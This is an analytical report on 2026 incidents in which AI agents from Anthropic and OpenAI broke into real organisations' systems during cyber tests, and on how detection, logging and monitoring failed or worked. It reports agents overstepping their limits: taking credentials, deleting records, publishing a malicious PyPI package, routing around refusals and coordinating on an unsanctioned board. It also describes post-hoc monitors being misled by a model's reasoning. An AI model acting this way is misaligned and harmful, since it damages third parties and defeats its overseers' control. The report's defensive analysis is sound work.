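The models' failure to realise that the systems were real doesn't fully explain the incidents. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company and continued anyway. When researchers reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

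OpenAI's isolation failed differently at Hugging Face, because the agents used a previously unknown flaw that checking the settings might not have revealed. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

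People disagree about what failed at the Medicare portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that the site's own archived code directed visitors to a service that required no login. If so, the agent may have used the site exactly as its code directed. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, described something closer to a vulnerability, but also said that the agent had not needed a private account or password. The difference matters for whether anyone broke the law, but on either account the portal lacked a permission check that would have kept the agent out.

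One preventive control worked in that case. The health institute refused the agent's first requests, but the agent then looked elsewhere. The institute could have logged the refusals, and Services Australia could have logged the later access, but only OpenAI's record of the agent contained both. An alert that triggers when an agent is refused and then tries another route would therefore have been most useful at OpenAI.

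### Who noticed

When Anthropic published its July disclosure, it had reached only two of the three affected organisations, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) also makes clear. Neither had detected the intrusion. Press reports often say that two of the three hadn't noticed, which makes it sound as if the third had. A summary later in Anthropic's post says that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, without making an exception for the third.

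Reports of the Indian cases also differ slightly. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* says that most of the organisations were unaware of the access, while ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) says that none detected it. "None" seems to be the better reading because it fits the advisory's wording as Hindustan Times quotes it.

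The Medicare case follows the same pattern. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't emailed Services Australia, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Hugging Face may have noticed its intruder when the others didn't partly because the attack was much noisier. It involved about 700 agents, while each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model. Some of the quieter intrusions also used real credentials. Rajesh Chhabra of the security firm Acronis told Business Standard that this kind of access sets off no alarms because the login is valid. But Hugging Face is the only clear success among these cases, so nobody can tell from them whether the noise or a better security team made the difference.

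An outside service can also stop part of an attack without revealing the rest. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the credentials the model took from it gave access to more of the company's infrastructure. The company had not reported the intrusion to Anthropic. Monitoring tools like this scanner need protection too, especially if they handle dangerous material and hold credentials.

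The developers didn't notice at the time either. Neither Anthropic nor the breached organisations had spotted the intrusions, according to O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic started its review because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also found the Australian cases while reviewing its records after that incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Much of what the public knows about these intrusions therefore came to light because Hugging Face noticed one of them. OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible for that attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

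### Eighty-eight days at the Medicare portal

Sources seem to disagree about when OpenAI learned of the Medicare access. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives 11 August, while according to the tabled documents, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The documents use Australian time, which probably explains the extra day. OpenAI therefore knew of the access about four weeks before it told anyone in the Australian government.

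The whole delay divides into four parts, all in Australian time:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the access until OpenAI recorded the incident | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Until Services Australia's security team saw the email | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
| Until Services Australia took the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

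In Schwartau's terms, detection and response together took about 88 days, and OpenAI accounted for 83 of them. It had sent the email to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. A phone call to the right person might have saved a day or two, but telling Services Australia on 12 August would have saved four weeks. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to inform people even with partial information.

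The delay may not have let this agent take more data, since Services Australia found no evidence of continuing access. But anyone else who found the weakness could presumably still have exploited it.

OpenAI has since started monitoring agents in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. Kwon said this allowed the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, but it isn't clear from his account whether that period began with the access or the alarm. OpenAI is also describing its own improvement, although the government it warned could contradict the claim.

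Anthropic was late to notice its incidents almost entirely because it had not looked. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. Evidence of the earliest had been in its records since April. The runs in all four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a monitor that took an hour to raise an alarm might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

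Later reviews are less useful against deliberate attackers. In a separate criminal campaign that CERT-In discovered through its own investigations, AI tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours.

### What the records established

Anthropic had detailed transcripts, but its first search missed some. The AI agent it used to select runs that might have had internet access overlooked a set that did. Anthropic found the January incident while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

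The fuller investigation also changed Anthropic's account of what had happened. According to the July post, Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows. The later assessment adds that the model deleted records. In July, Anthropic had also written that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

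The same problem can affect a monitor. Anthropic tested several of its newer safeguards on the first three incidents. Its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers used in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. But monitors that read the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on its conclusion that nothing real was at stake. CERT-In similarly warns that a later review "can miss activity that a model's reasoning makes appear legitimate". The test result and the warning both support Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from its auto-mode judge.

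At the Medicare portal, investigators could compare OpenAI's records of the agent's run with Services Australia's own logs, which the agency checked to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. At least one discrepancy remains unexplained. OpenAI's first email said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* lists credentials among the things the agent viewed. Outsiders could not check either account because neither side had released the agent's activity logs by late September.

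Even less is known about the Indian cases. The Indian Express notes that nobody has said which companies' agents were involved, which organisations they reached, which datasets they accessed or how long the activity lasted. CERT-In does report that agents found the same exposed credential more than once and reused it in separate operations. That suggests the AI companies' records were good enough to connect different runs.

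On 18 September, 91 days after the access on 19 June, Services Australia was still using its logs to check OpenAI's account. If it had kept logs for only 90 days, the entries for 19 June would already have been deleted. CERT-In recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days, but 180 days would have been too short for Anthropic's January incident, which Anthropic found in August, at least 182 days later.

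### Would basic prevention have been enough?

CERT-In traced all the recent AI-driven incidents it had observed to ordinary weaknesses, such as passwords left in code and old services still running. Sandeep Shukla, the director of IIIT Hyderabad, told The Indian Express that the lesson was about "our organisations failing to do their job". Kwon described the Medicare access as "not super-sophisticated", and Anthropic's models used basic techniques. If simple precautions would have stopped most of these intrusions, organisations should arguably take them before buying a monitoring system.

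IBM's 2026 survey of breached organisations seems to support this. It reportedly found that 92% of those with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls. But the percentage doesn't show how much the controls would have helped, because it says nothing about organisations that had no breach. Let $a$ be the share of all comparable organisations that lack these controls. The risk of a breach without them, divided by the risk with them, is

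$$\frac{0.92/a}{0.08/(1-a)}.$$

If 70% of comparable organisations lack the controls, those without them are about five times as likely to have a breach as those with them. If 92% lack them, the controls make no visible difference. Access controls for AI systems are new enough that the higher figure could be right. Organisations may also judge their controls more harshly after a breach.

The details of the cases are better evidence than the percentage. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments as intended would have prevented all four of its incidents. Exposed passwords are also easy to replace, and replacing them protects against human intruders too.

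But doing the basics first requires knowing which of them are missing. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open until Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. The Indian organisations probably didn't know their credentials were exposed, or they would have changed them. Checks before a test would also have helped, and Anthropic says it should have validated every route to the internet. Even so, monitoring revealed several faults that routine prevention had left in place. The Hugging Face attack began with a flaw in the test environment that no checklist of known weaknesses would have included.

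CERT-In recommends both access controls and monitoring. It says developers should block all outside connections except those a test needs, and enforce this in the network and "not through instructions to the model". They should also watch agents as they work, log each request and stop a run automatically if the agent contacts an outside system. For organisations that run their own agents, CERT-In recommends a separate, short-lived identity for each run, with least privilege and a tamper-resistant log. Some of these measures are cheap. A clinic could replace exposed passwords and start keeping better logs within a week.

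### What the cases leave out

The agents in the Anthropic and Medicare cases were running without some of the safeguards that public products have. So was Mythos 5 in another incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These cases therefore can't show how often an ordinary assistant with its safeguards on would do the same. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

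In all of these cases, the agents also reached other organisations' systems. The clinic's assistant would more likely misuse access it already has, as the coding assistant in the NordLayer case did when it read every password in a file.

The developers usually chose what to disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day, and planned to go back as far as November 2025. A company that doesn't search for incidents may appear to have a better record than one that does.

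Australia plans to make reporting mandatory. Infobae reports that the government has accepted the recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare case, though its announcement gave no deadlines or penalties. Mandatory reporting should reduce selective disclosure, but like the GDPR's 72-hour rule, it depends on the company finding the incident. The Next Web points out that Anthropic's search shows how expensive finding incidents can be.

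Incidents that nobody noticed are missing from these accounts, which makes monitoring look more effective than it is. The accounts also miss some of monitoring's successes. An organisation that cuts an agent off after its first few requests may never appear in them, either because little happened or because it took the agent for an ordinary attacker.

If two groups search for the same incidents, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose developers find 100 intrusions in their records, organisations notice 20 themselves, and 10 are on both lists. The developers have found half of the intrusions that the organisations noticed. If they have also found half of all the others, the total is

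$$N = \frac{100 \times 20}{10} = 200.$$

The two lists together contain 110 intrusions, so 90 would remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the two groups find intrusions independently. In practice, both groups probably find noisy intrusions more easily, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Of the four cases here, only Hugging Face is on both lists, and OpenAI traced that attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face announced it. To make even a rough estimate, researchers would need to know how many of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI contacted had already noticed something, and how many other intrusions organisations had themselves traced to AI agents.
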